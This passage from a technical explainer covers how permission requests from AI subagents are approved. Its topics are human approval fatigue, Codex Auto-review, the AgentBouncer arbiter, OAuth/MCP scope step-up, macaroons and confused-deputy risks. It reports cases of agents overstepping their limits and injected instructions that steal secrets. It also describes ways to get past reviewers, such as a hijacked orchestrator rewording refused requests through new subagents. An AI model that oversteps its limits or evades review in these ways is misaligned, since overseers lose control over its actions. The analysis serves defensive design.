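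About three quarters of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. A production restart might therefore get more attention than a routine file edit. But people check less carefully under time pressure, and an engineer with a broken checkout is under a lot of it.

Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the requests may deserve approval.

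Public reports of harm are better evidence of what can go wrong. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often by turning off prompts altogether, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run. People report agents when something goes wrong, so these counts don't show how often approvals fail in general.

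The best evidence of change over time comes from code review and doesn't involve permission requests. When a coding agent proposes a change to a shared project, a human reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for revisions. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten such proposals on GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months.

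The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 42.4% in the last. The rise was smaller between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review over the same range of experience.

Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because it got better, which would be sensible. Yu and colleagues didn't measure its quality directly. They favour habituation, the tendency to react less to something familiar, as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

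A code reviewer can read the whole proposal, usually has hours to decide, and can often undo a bad decision later. Someone asked to approve a restart at 3 a.m. can see less of what is proposed, has less time to decide, and is less able to undo a mistake. Habituation is probably at least as strong for permission requests like this, but this study didn't test that.

### How Codex lets a model decide

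If people tire of prompts, a second model could answer them. Codex offers this as an option. It normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections it can use. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, it asks the user. With OpenAI's *Auto-review* turned on, most of these requests go to a separate reviewing agent:

1. The main agent requests approval for an exact action, such as running a command with network access.
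2. The reviewing agent gets a compact transcript with the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the proposed action. It doesn't see the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks for missing context, but rarely does.
3. If it approves, the action runs.
4. If it denies the request, Codex gives the main agent the reasons and tells it not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. The main agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.
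5. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn, Codex stops the turn.

The user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewing agent reviews the retry too, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, reports tests of the feature with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer. It illustrates the feature's use inside the company with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 would all have interrupted someone, but went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and denied seven. The main agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

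The company reports that its reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that its own users had approved. This shows that the reviewer seldom blocks requests that users approve, but it is weak evidence that the reviewer judges well, because some of those users may have approved requests without reading them.

Dangerous requests were too rare in OpenAI's real traffic to test on, so the researchers constructed some. The reviewer denied 90.3% of cases where an agent overstepped on its own, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of attacks that used hidden instructions to try to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test also covered destructive deletions and data tampering. According to OpenAI, most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block.

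The restart is closest to the first kind of test, in which the reviewer missed about one in ten overreaching actions. OpenAI found that more capable models judge better, so a newer reviewer might miss fewer. But these are OpenAI's own figures on its own test cases, and its testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer. Yan cites a 2026 stress test of permission systems, AmPermBench, in which automated review missed some cases when instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

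The reviewer also only sees actions that ask to leave the sandbox. If the sandbox already allows an action, nobody reviews it.

### AgentBouncer judges what a command actually does

A reviewer that reads commands can miss what they do. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool advertised as checking the format of a code change. It performs the check but also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. Neither the command nor its output gives any sign of the deletion.

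AgentBouncer checks *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file, delete a file or start another program. It pauses each relevant call before the call takes effect. A preset list of 60 rules immediately allows common, trusted calls, and a cache reuses earlier decisions from the same run. All other calls go to a language model called the *arbiter*.

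The arbiter sees the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for it and the specific system call. It judges whether that call is safe and whether the task needs it:

- It denies an unsafe call even if the task needs it.
- It allows a call that is safe and clearly necessary.
- Otherwise, the less necessary the call seems, the surer the arbiter must be that it is safe.

In the example, the arbiter allows the format check and denies the deletion. The tool gets an ordinary permission error, and AgentBouncer adds an explanation to the output the agent reads, so the agent can continue the rest of its work.

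Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks on a coding agent, which used four methods, including hidden instructions and malicious tools. Without any defence, 99.41% of the attacks succeeded, and with AgentBouncer, 10.59% did. AgentBouncer caused only 0.25% of harmless tool calls to fail. When there was no attack, the agent solved 72.94% of its programming tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it. The reviews added an average of 47 seconds and less than half a US cent per task.

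The arbiter made far fewer disruptive refusals than the people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did; those people denied 14% of legitimate requests with the fullest prompt. But the tests aren't comparable, because refusing one system call often leaves the rest of a tool working, whereas refusing a request to send a file stops the whole step. The arbiter's insight into system calls also wouldn't help much with the payments restart. At the operating system level, the subagent's machine would show only a network request to the payments service, and the real effect would happen elsewhere. The arbiter can read the address and content of most such requests, but it can't see how many customers are halfway through paying.

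### Can a reviewing model be an approver?

A reviewing model, like the orchestrator, has no permissions over the payments service, so it can't authorize a restart by itself, however well it judges the request.

The engineer can, however, assign some decisions to the model in advance. For example, the engineer might allow it to approve one restart of the payments service tonight if the logs show that the service has run out of database connections. If the subagent then requests a restart and the model judges that the condition holds, the permission still comes from the engineer, because the model only checked whether the request fell within what the engineer granted.

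This satisfies the traceable form as long as three things are true:

- The person who set the limits held the permission and had the right to give it to an agent. In case (c), the engineer can't assign the decision to a model, but the payments team can.
- The limits identify the task closely enough. "Approve whatever seems reasonable" would hand the model all of the engineer's authority.
- The model correctly decides that the request is within the limits. If it approves a restart for a different incident, nobody granted that permission for that task, so the approval breaks the rule.

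A model will sometimes make the last kind of mistake, so ordinary software should enforce whatever limits it can check. This software can count restarts and compare service names. The model then only has to judge whether the logs support the diagnosis, and a wrong judgment causes one unnecessary restart.

The strict form is harder to satisfy because it also requires the orchestrator to have the permission, and a model's approval doesn't give the orchestrator that permission.

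Codex follows much of this arrangement. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since it only decides requests that would otherwise go to the user. An approved command runs under the user's account, so it can't do more on that machine than the user could. Companies can write the reviewer's policy, which overrides the user's. But the reviewing model has to interpret that policy, and if it misreads the text, it can approve a request the policy forbids.

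AgentBouncer's arbiter only blocks some actions of an agent that already has broad access to its environment, so it isn't an approver in this sense. The arbiter's mistakes can leave the agent with too much authority, but never with more than it started with.

Someone still has to write the limits, and Yan's results suggest that many people won't. Only 26 of the 140 rules in that experiment settled anything in advance. Administrators who know the payments service may be more willing to write limits than members of the public were with a fictional assistant. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may come from fatigue or deadlines. This makes past approvals a poor basis for setting limits. For example, if an engineer approved 20 restarts without reading the requests, those approvals don't show that the engineer would consider another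 restart acceptable.

### What a chain of agents adds

None of these studies tested requests passed up through a chain of agents, so the rest of this section is inference. A chain seems likely to make requests harder to judge, because the approver sees a step several agents away from the goal they set, and because requests from many subagents can arrive together.

Distance from the goal matters because the approver has to connect the step with what came before it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people still approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests that depended on a series of earlier steps, whether they saw the log or the consequence statement. One agent took all of those steps. If an orchestrator and three subagents had shared them, the approver would also have had to work out which agent gave what to which. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said of subagents'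 actions and instructions, "honestly, you can't really perceive that".

A reviewing model could have the same trouble. A subagent's conversation begins with the orchestrator's instructions, not the engineer's. Suppose the engineer asked only why checkout was slow, and the orchestrator told the subagent to get checkout working again. A reviewer that reads only the subagent's conversation would judge a restart to be part of the job. The reviewer needs to see the engineer's own words, as a human approver does.

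A reviewer may also need the history of the other subagents. One subagent could copy raw invoice rows into a file, and another, which has no information about the rows, could ask to send it. In tests, Hossain and colleagues' monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on such combinations of steps when it had its full record of earlier steps, but only 16 without its running record. A reviewer that starts afresh with each subagent would have a similar gap.

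When many requests arrive together, the engineer has less attention for each one. Reading the fullest prompt took about 33 seconds in the experiment. If ten subagents each send two requests in the middle of an incident, reading them all at that rate would take about 11 minutes. An engineer under that pressure might well approve them as a batch. Reducing the number of requests would help more than asking the engineer to concentrate, and a reviewing model could handle some of them because it doesn't tire.

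But a reviewing model's errors may be more correlated than those of several human reviewers. If a misleading explanation persuades the model once, the same explanation will probably persuade it again when another subagent uses it.

A hijacked orchestrator can also resend a refused request through a new subagent, with different wording. In the experiment, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests even with the best prompt. If five such requests each had an independent 24.2% chance of approval, the probability of at least one being approved would be 1 − 0.758⁵, or about 75%. A person who recognised the repetition would approve fewer of them, so the prompt should show earlier refusals of the same action.

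An automatic limit on denials must also cover the whole chain. Codex stops a turn after three denials in a row, but its subagents work in separate threads. If each thread has its own count, ten subagents could each be denied the same restart twice without reaching the limit. Counting denials by the action requested and the original task would stop the third attempt, whichever subagent made it.

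## What should an approval actually give the subagent?

At 03:05 the on-call engineer reads the request and presses "Approve". The payments service doesn't receive that click, so another system has to turn the decision into a credential that the service can check. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an Internet-Draft whose authors work at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, requires an authorisation server to issue a grant before a confirmation on a screen counts as authorisation.

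A2A can carry the request to the engineer, but section 7.6.4 of its working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, leaves the scope, format, validity and revocation of an approval to the agent's implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension. Unless one of these provides otherwise, nobody may assume that a credential from one pause covers later messages on the same task. So if the subagent restarts payments, sees no improvement and wants to try again, it can't rely on the first approval by default.

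Somebody therefore has to define the approval more exactly. Otherwise one company's agent could take "yes" to mean a single restart, and another's could take it as permission for restarts all night.

### A token for one restart

AGNTCY sketches a scoped token for almost the same incident. The table adapts it to the checkout example and adds two limits, one on how many times the token can be used and one on passing it on.

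| Field | Value for the payments restart | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorisation server | The payments service can't tell whether the token is genuine |
| Person | The on-call engineer | Nobody can check that the permission came from someone who held it |
| Key | A fingerprint of the diagnostic subagent's public key | Anyone who finds a copy of the token can use it |
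| Chain of actors | The diagnostic subagent, started by the orchestrator | An investigator can't reconstruct which agents took part |
| Task | The identifier of the subagent's task | The subagent can use the approval for a different incident |
| Action and resource | Restart the payments service in production | An approval for one service can restart another, or delete it |
| Expiry | 03:15 | A forgotten token can interrupt a healthy checkout in the morning |
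| Number of uses | One | The subagent can restart payments repeatedly until 03:15 |
| Passing on | Forbidden | The subagent can obtain a token for an agent that the engineer has never heard of |

Most of these failures involve a genuine token. *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026) uses the term *context diversion* for cases where a service accepts valid credentials for the wrong task, actor or target. The draft proposes that the service compare the grant, the key, the connection and its own policy, and accept a request only if they all describe the same interaction.

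**Action and resource.** An ordinary OAuth *scope* is a short label such as "services:restart", which usually covers every service of that kind. *Rich Authorization Requests*, an OAuth extension, replaces the label with a structured description. AGNTCY's version has separate entries for the action (restart), the server that offers the tool, and the target (payments-api). Both sides still have to agree on what those entries mean. The engineer's goal, "find out why checkout is slow and fix it", isn't in the token because the payments service can't check a call against free text.

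Even a structured description can leave out something important. The restart tool might offer a gradual restart, which replaces servers one at a time, and an immediate one, which drops every payment in progress. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a post from a company that sells login software, recommends including a fingerprint of the exact arguments in the approval. This prevents the subagent from getting approval for a gradual restart and then carrying out an immediate one. But any correction, even to a mistyped server name, needs a new approval.

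**Key.** A *bearer token* works for whoever has it. With *proof of possession*, the subagent's software also signs each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature against the key fingerprint in the token. A copy of the token is useless without the key. The signature has to cover the request's method as well as its path. Kasselman and colleagues point out that signing the path alone leaves the method unprotected, and the method can determine whether a request reads a record or deletes it.

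Their draft forbids giving the language model access to any credentials, because a hidden instruction could make it reveal them. So the program that runs the agents should hold their keys, as it does for signed requests.

A **task** limit works only if the payments service can tell which task a call belongs to. If the subagent reports its own task identifier, a hijacked subagent can report the one in the token, so the enforcement point should supply the identifier. Having the identifier also doesn't prove who is making a request. *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension*, from the security company Mindgard, warns that under a new MCP extension for long-running work, anyone who has a task's identifier can read its result, insert responses or cancel it. It advises developers to check who is making each request.

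**Expiry.** AGNTCY's sample token expires 30 minutes after the sample task paused. AGNTCY also says the authority should end when the task does, but closing the task doesn't by itself disable a token that the service checks offline. Either the service has to be notified that the task has closed, or the token has to expire so soon that the delay hardly matters. The same applies if the engineer withdraws the approval at 03:07. Kasselman and colleagues recommend notifying the affected services when a token is revoked, and those services must then stop accepting it without undue delay.

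**Number of uses.** To limit an approval to one use, the payments service records the token's unique identifier and refuses the token the second time. But if the network fails just after the restart, the subagent can't tell whether the restart happened, and the service will refuse a retry. It would be better for the service to save the result of the first call and return it when the same request arrives again.

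Proof of possession stops another agent from using a copied token, but the subagent might exchange the token for a new one in another agent's name, so the authorisation server has to refuse such exchanges. The server can't stop the subagent from making the restart call at another agent's request, which is the confused-deputy problem again. The limits on action, task and uses at least keep the damage to one restart of one service.

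### How much of this exists

Several of the parts come from published OAuth standards: Rich Authorization Requests, the "act" field for the chain of actors, and DPoP, a method of proving possession of a key. AGNTCY's example token combines them with an A2A task identifier, but AGNTCY doesn't issue such tokens. Its requirements for a future version include limits on delegation and a rule on reuse during a task.

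Other proposals supply some of the missing limits. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) would bind a token to a task and let an agent pass only a subset of its privileges to a subagent. *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026) includes a maximum number of accesses for each subagent. Liu and Yuan's expired draft, *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Profile for OAuth Transaction Tokens* (2025), proposed putting A2A's chain of calls inside a token. The A2A project also hosts the experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) for authorisation during a task, but warns that it may change in ways that break compatibility.

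*Transaction tokens*, also still a draft, limit the harm if an access token leaks inside a service. The restart tool may consist of several small programs that call one another. If each forwards the subagent's access token, an attacker who finds it in a log or crash report might use it for a different action. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token on arrival for a transaction token, which works only for that transaction with its exact details.

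### Where the new authority lands

The authorisation server could apply the same approval in three ways. It could widen the orchestrator's grant and let the orchestrator pass the permission to the subagent. It could widen a grant that all the agents on one connection share. Or it could issue the token described above, which only the subagent can use.

In the table, the two wider grants last until the end of the engineer's shift, while the token expires at 03:15.

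| Where the authority lands | Strict form | Traceable form | Who can restart payments at 04:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's grant | Met | Met for this restart, broken if an agent later uses the permission for another task | The orchestrator, and any subagent to which it gives the permission |
| A grant shared by everyone on the connection | Met | Met for this restart, broken if an agent later uses the permission for another task | Every agent on the connection |
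| A token for the subagent alone | Broken, unless the engineer counts as the caller | Met | Nobody |

The shared grant passes the strict test only trivially. If every agent has the same permissions, each subagent's set equals its caller's, which still counts as a subset. The grant doesn't narrow any subagent's permissions, so one that only formats reports can now restart payments.

The token leaves the least authority behind but is the only one of the three that breaks the strict form, which is a good reason not to judge an approval by the subset test alone. An organisation that needs the strict form can treat the engineer as the subagent's caller for this one permission, as described earlier, or issue the authority in advance in a dormant state (explained in the last part of this section).

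*OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* gives the group a shared permission scope and each subagent its own list of resources, operations and a maximum access count. A subagent's permissions can't be broader than the group's. These individual limits can keep the report formatter from receiving permission for the production restart, but the group's scope must already include the restart before any subagent can receive it.

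### How the Model Context Protocol adds a permission

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An *MCP server* offers the tools, and an *MCP client*, part of the application that runs the agent, holds the connection and its token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification, in its July 2026 revision, describes how a client gets more authority during a task. Applied to the checkout example, with an infrastructure server that offers both log reading and restarts, the process is:

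1. The client calls the restart tool with a token that has only the scope "logs:read".
2. The server refuses with status 403, the error code "insufficient_scope" and the scope it needs, "services:restart".
3. The client adds that scope to the ones it requested before, which gives "logs:read services:restart".
4. The client sends the engineer to the authorisation server, usually in a browser, to approve the combined list.
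5. The client receives a new token and retries the call.

A single response from the server should name every scope the operation needs, so that the engineer doesn't have to approve them one by one. The client should retry only a few times before it treats the refusal as permanent.

When a server returns an "insufficient_scope" error, a client acting for a user should normally try to get the extra scope, while one acting on its own behalf may stop. A server enforcing a deliberate ban, such as the payments team's weekend ban, should therefore send a plain refusal without that code, so that the client isn't prompted to ask for more authority.

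The MCP specification defines roles for the client, the server and the authorisation server, but none for a subagent. If an orchestrator and five subagents work through one client, the client uses the new token for all six. The new authority becomes part of their shared grant, and the token doesn't identify to the infrastructure server which agent needed it.

### The loop, and the fix

For a time, following this process could trap the user in a loop. Soormally, in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, describes what happened when his company, WunderGraph, tested its server with an official example client. The client began with permission to read employee data and then tried to change a record:

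1. The server refused the change and asked for "employees:write".
2. The client requested a token with only that scope, replacing "employees:read".
3. The new token could write but not read, so the next request that needed "employees:read" failed.
4. The client requested only "employees:read" and lost "employees:write" again.

The browser kept opening for another approval. Soormally traced this to one line of code that replaced the old scopes instead of adding to them.

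The specification was partly responsible. It recommended that servers list the scopes a client already had along with the missing one, and replacing the old list would then have worked. But under its security guidance, servers were to request exactly what the operation needed, and WunderGraph's server did. Soormally argued that the client should add the new scopes to its old ones, because the server has the requirements for each operation, while the client has the list of scopes it has collected so far. WunderGraph also added a server option to include the old scopes, for clients that still replaced them.

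The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol matches Soormally's position. Servers need to list only the scopes for the current operation, and clients combine them with the earlier ones. The current draft keeps this rule.

### What accumulation leaves behind

The fix has a cost for least privilege. If the client starts with the scopes G₀ and receives challenges for C₁, C₂ and so on, then after n approvals it has

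Gₙ = G₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

Each set contains the previous one, and no step removes a scope. After the payments restart, the client still has "services:restart". Tokens expire, but the client may have a *refresh token*, which gets it a new access token without another approval. The next time the client needs another scope, it includes "services:restart" in that request too.

Over a long session, a client that asks for each permission only when needed can thus end up with the broad standing grant that this approach was supposed to avoid. Asking this way is still better than granting everything at the start, because the engineer sees each permission at least once and the client never gets the ones it doesn't need. But the scope doesn't record that the engineer approved the restart for one incident.

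The rule's wording could also lead a client to ask again for a permission the engineer refused. The specification tells clients in one place to keep previously *granted* scopes, and in another to combine new scopes with those previously *requested*. Suppose the engineer declines "services:restart", and an hour later the subagent needs to read a configuration file. A client that follows the second wording literally will request the restart scope again, in the same list as the harmless one. Client developers should leave out any scope the user declined.

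A client could also keep two tokens, an ordinary one with "logs:read" and another with whatever the restart requires. It would discard the second after using it for the restart. This also avoids the loop, because the client never overwrites the ordinary token. The specification recommends accumulation but doesn't require it, so it seems to allow this design. The design works only if the authorisation server will issue a narrow token alongside the ordinary one, and the restart scope would still cover more than one service unless the server used a more precise description.

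Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, propose the opposite. Their agent collects all the scopes that a workflow needs and asks for one approval, which saves the user from repeated prompts. That suits a monthly report whose steps never change. It wouldn't have helped with the slow checkout, where the need for a restart emerged only during the work. *Authorization use cases* (2026) notes that this can happen with agents' tasks in general. An agent asked to aggregate its scopes in advance would have to guess which ones it needed, and would have good reason to request too many.

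### More permission or a fresh login?

A server might reject a request even though the token has the right scope. In WorkOS's example, an agent tries to delete a production database with a scope that the user granted three hours earlier. The server needs confirmation that the user is still present, which a wider scope wouldn't provide.

RFC 9470, OAuth's Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol, covers this case. It is different from MCP's Step-Up Authorization Flow, despite the similar name.

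| | MCP's request for more scope | RFC 9470's request for a login |
|---|---|---|
| What the server wants to know | Whether the client has permission for this action | Whether the person has proved their identity recently and strongly enough |
| Response | 403, "insufficient_scope" | 401, "insufficient_user_authentication" |
| What the server can specify | The missing scopes | The maximum age of the login and the method |
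| Effect on the grant | It grows | It stays the same |

A stale login means the user may be away, so an agent that treats it as a missing permission acquires more authority when the user may not be there. WorkOS observes that long agent sessions make stale logins common, because refreshing a token doesn't update the time of the person's last login. If an engineer signed in at 18:00, that login is nine hours old when the restart request arrives.

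For the payments restart, the server needs both the scope the subagent lacks and a login, which should prove that the person approving at 3 a.m. is the engineer and not someone else at an unlocked laptop. The engineer could log in and approve the request in one visit to the authorisation server. But a login doesn't make the engineer read the request, so it can't prevent the careless approvals described in the previous section.

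MCP hasn't adopted RFC 9470, but WorkOS suggests a workaround using an existing MCP feature, *URL mode elicitation*, which lets a server pause a tool call and send the user to a web page. The server requires a fresh login there, then issues a short-lived, single-use approval. It must also check who opens the link. Otherwise Alice could start a request, trick Bob into completing it, and get access in Bob's name. MCP forbids using the feature as a substitute for its normal authorisation, and WorkOS acknowledges that the boundary isn't entirely clear. WorkOS also sells a product that performs the login, but the difference between the two requests comes from published standards.

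As an alternative, Kasselman and colleagues suggest having the authorisation server send a confirmation request to the user's phone. They note that the protocol for this is designed for the client to start the exchange, so it works poorly when the need for confirmation arises partway through an action.

### Authority that waits for a confirmation

An organisation could give the subagent the new authority at the start, rather than after the engineer's decision, but in a form that doesn't work until someone confirms it. *Macaroons*, a type of credential that a team mostly at Google published in 2014, can work this way.

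A macaroon is a permission followed by a list of conditions, called *caveats*. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a text into a short value. Nobody can compute the value without the key or work backwards from the value to the key. If K is a secret that only the payments service knows, the service starts the macaroon with

s₀ = HMAC(K, "restart production payments")

Whoever holds the macaroon can add a caveat by computing

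s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "before 03:30")

and passing on s₁ instead of s₀. The recipient can add more caveats in the same way, but can't remove this one, because that would require s₀. The service knows K, so it can recompute the whole sequence and compare the result. Attenuation is thus built in, and an agent can narrow its authority without contacting the service.

A *third-party caveat* requires confirmation from someone other than the service. For the restart, it could work like this:

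1. At 02:40, when the engineer hands over the task, the payments service issues the orchestrator a macaroon for the restart. One caveat requires the company's approval service to confirm that the engineer agrees.
2. That caveat contains a fresh key, k, in two encrypted forms. The approval service can read one of them, together with the condition it must check. The payments service can recover the other when it verifies the macaroon.
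3. The orchestrator adds "before 03:30" and gives the macaroon to the subagent. Neither agent can restart anything with it yet.
4. The subagent finds the fault and sends the caveat to the approval service, which asks the engineer.
5. If the engineer agrees, the approval service uses k to create a second macaroon, called a *discharge*. It can add caveats of its own, such as an earlier expiry.
6. The subagent ties the discharge to its original macaroon, so that nobody can combine it with a different one, and presents both.
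7. The payments service verifies the original with K, recovers k, verifies the discharge and restarts the service.

This satisfies the strict form of the rule because a grant includes its limits. The orchestrator's grant contains "restart payments if the engineer confirms". The subagent's grant is narrower: "restart payments if the engineer confirms, before 03:30". The engineer's answer makes the condition true but changes neither grant, so the subagent's grant is still a subset of the orchestrator's. This also satisfies the traceable form, as long as the engineer confirms the restart for this incident.

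An outer limit fixed in advance restricts what a bad approval can release, even though the subagent can do something at 03:06 that it couldn't do at 03:04. Someone set that limit at 02:40, before the agents had read any log line in which an attacker might have planted instructions. Even if the engineer is tired and the request is misleading, an approval can release only a payments restart. A newly issued token could carry any permission the engineer has. The approval tokens in *Bounded Agents* are similar in that they release an action already in scope and can't add a new one.

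Somebody has to anticipate the permission, though, and at 02:40 nobody suspected payments. The company could give every on-call task a dormant permission to restart any one production service, but then a single careless confirmation could take down a service unrelated to checkout. Narrower dormant permissions make it more likely that the agents will need one that nobody prepared.

Macaroons also need some of the same additions as other tokens. A plain macaroon is a bearer credential, so it needs a caveat that ties it to the subagent's key, and the payments service still has to keep a record to enforce a limit of one use. Only someone with K can verify a macaroon, so signed tokens are better suited to chains in which several companies have to check the narrowing themselves. MCP's core authorisation specification is based on OAuth and doesn't define an equivalent.

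Third-party caveats are particularly useful in case (c), where the payments team reserves restarts for itself. The macaroon can have two, one for the engineer and one for the team, so that it doesn't work until both have confirmed.

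## Can the work go to an agent that already has the permission?

Rerouting sends the work to an agent that already has the permission, so no grants have to change. In the checkout incident, there are three ways to do this.

The subagent can hand the step back to its caller. In case (a), the orchestrator restarts the staging service itself. In case (b), the orchestrator hands the step back to the engineer, who restarts payments by hand.

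The orchestrator can also send the step to an agent that already has the permission. The payments team might run its own operations agent that is allowed to restart the payments service. The orchestrator would send that agent the diagnosis and ask it to restart the service.

The agents can also redesign the task. Suppose the logs show that a staging service, connected to the production database by mistake, is using the connections that the payments service needs. Restarting the staging service frees them, so nobody has to change anything in the payments service.

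The agents should look for such a plan before anyone requests more authority. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has to write a report from approved records. It could process the records locally, or fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, so someone who sees only that plan would think the task needs them too. Some plans are hard to rank, such as one that reads sensitive local files and one that sends less sensitive data to another company. A person or a policy then has to determine which to use.

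A redesigned task uses only permissions that the agents already have for it. Sending the step to a more privileged agent is riskier because the agent that requests the step has different permissions from the agent that performs it.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The classic account of this risk is by Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*. It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

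1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX.
2. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
4. A user learned that SYSX also contained a billing file called BILL, and gave that name.
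5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw the compiler's licence and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse to write outside the user's directory, because users have good reasons to put output elsewhere. It can't refuse all output to SYSX, because some users may legitimately write there. A list of sensitive files would need updating whenever somebody added a sensitive file. The code that wrote the output had been correct, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler its licence.

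The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence. It was supposed to use the licence for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using.

### The same structure in a chain of agents

In case (d), the subagent holds the payments team's restart permission, and the orchestrator, which doesn't, can tell it what to do.

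| At Tymshare | In case (d) |
|---|---|
| A user who can't write to the billing file | An orchestrator that can't restart production payments |
| The compiler | The diagnostic subagent |
| A licence to write in SYSX, meant for statistics | A restart permission, meant for the payments team's incidents |
| A file name from the user | A service name from the orchestrator |
| The operating system checks the compiler's licence | The payments service checks the subagent's token |

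If the subagent does what it is told, the grants before and after the restart are identical:

- C = {read logs, restart staging services}
- S = {read logs, restart production payments}

But the orchestrator can now bring about a restart of production payments, as well as everything in C. Its grant hasn't changed, so an audit that only looks for changed grants would miss this increase in its effective power.

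*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this failure, the confused deputy, for a user and an agent. It occurs when an action reaches a target that the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. In the paper's example, a user without access to the personnel database asks for all employees' salaries, and an agent with administrative access returns them.

Taken literally, this definition also covers a payment service that charges a card for a shop that has no access to the card network, even if the cardholder agreed to the charge. So the definition alone isn't enough to distinguish misuse from an ordinary service.

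### Checking every caller

One answer is to check the whole chain. Java, the programming language, did this with *stack inspection*. A running program keeps a *call stack*, which lists the procedures in progress, each called by the one before. Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, describe the check that ran before a protected action, such as opening a file:

1. Java looked at the most recent procedure on the stack.
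2. If the local policy didn't allow that procedure's code to take the action, Java refused.
3. If the procedure had explicitly enabled the privilege, Java allowed the action and looked no further. Only code that held a privilege could enable it.
4. If the procedure had disabled the privilege, Java refused.
5. Otherwise, Java moved to the procedure that had called this one and repeated the check.

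If the check reached the end of the stack without a decision, Netscape refused the action, while Sun and Microsoft allowed it.

*Stack Inspection* (Fournet and Gordon, 2002) explains that, without the third step, the only available rights are those that every caller has. In case (d), the orchestrator and the subagent share only the right to read logs, so the restart fails.

The third step lets trusted code use its own permission when its caller lacks it. Fournet and Gordon describe a trusted display function that also writes to a performance log. An *applet*, a small program downloaded from the web, may display text but not write files. The log write would fail when an applet called the function, so the function enables its own file privilege for that one write.

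The payments team could similarly let its operations agent restart the service for callers that can't do so themselves. Software that applies the team's rules should then decide whether the agent takes responsibility for the restart. If the agent's language model could decide freely, a persuasive message from the orchestrator would be enough to bypass the check.

Stack inspection also has a gap, because it checks only procedures still in progress. In another of Fournet and Gordon's examples, trusted code asks an applet for a file name, the applet returns "secrets" and finishes, and the trusted code then displays that file. The check passes because the applet is no longer on the stack. A log-reading agent could likewise return a diagnosis that contains an attacker's instruction and then finish. If the orchestrator then restarted a staging service because of that instruction, a check of the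 current callers would find only the orchestrator, which has the permission. So handing a step back to the caller isn't automatically safe either.

### Why Java dropped the mechanism

Stack inspection was part of Java's Security Manager, which OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021) deprecated, partly for a reason that resembles the drawback of the strict form in long chains. Developers had to give an application every permission its libraries needed, even those the application never used itself. Library authors could prevent this by taking responsibility in the right places, but the rules were too complex for most of them. Developers often gave the code all permissions instead.

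*JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) reports that Java's Security Manager required over 1,000 library methods to check permissions and over 1,200 to assert their own, stronger permissions. Few applications turned the Security Manager on, and most of those granted all permissions. Java 24 permanently disabled it, and a later release will remove its remaining API (Oracle, *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*).

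Some of the reasons for removing Java's Security Manager don't apply to agents. Browsers had stopped running applets, and the permission checks slowed programs down. A chain of agents has far fewer calls, and each already takes seconds, so a check adds little delay. But the spread of unneeded permissions is also a problem for agents, because an organisation that checks every agent in a chain will be under pressure to give them all the permission that only the last one needs.

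### Making the requester supply the authority

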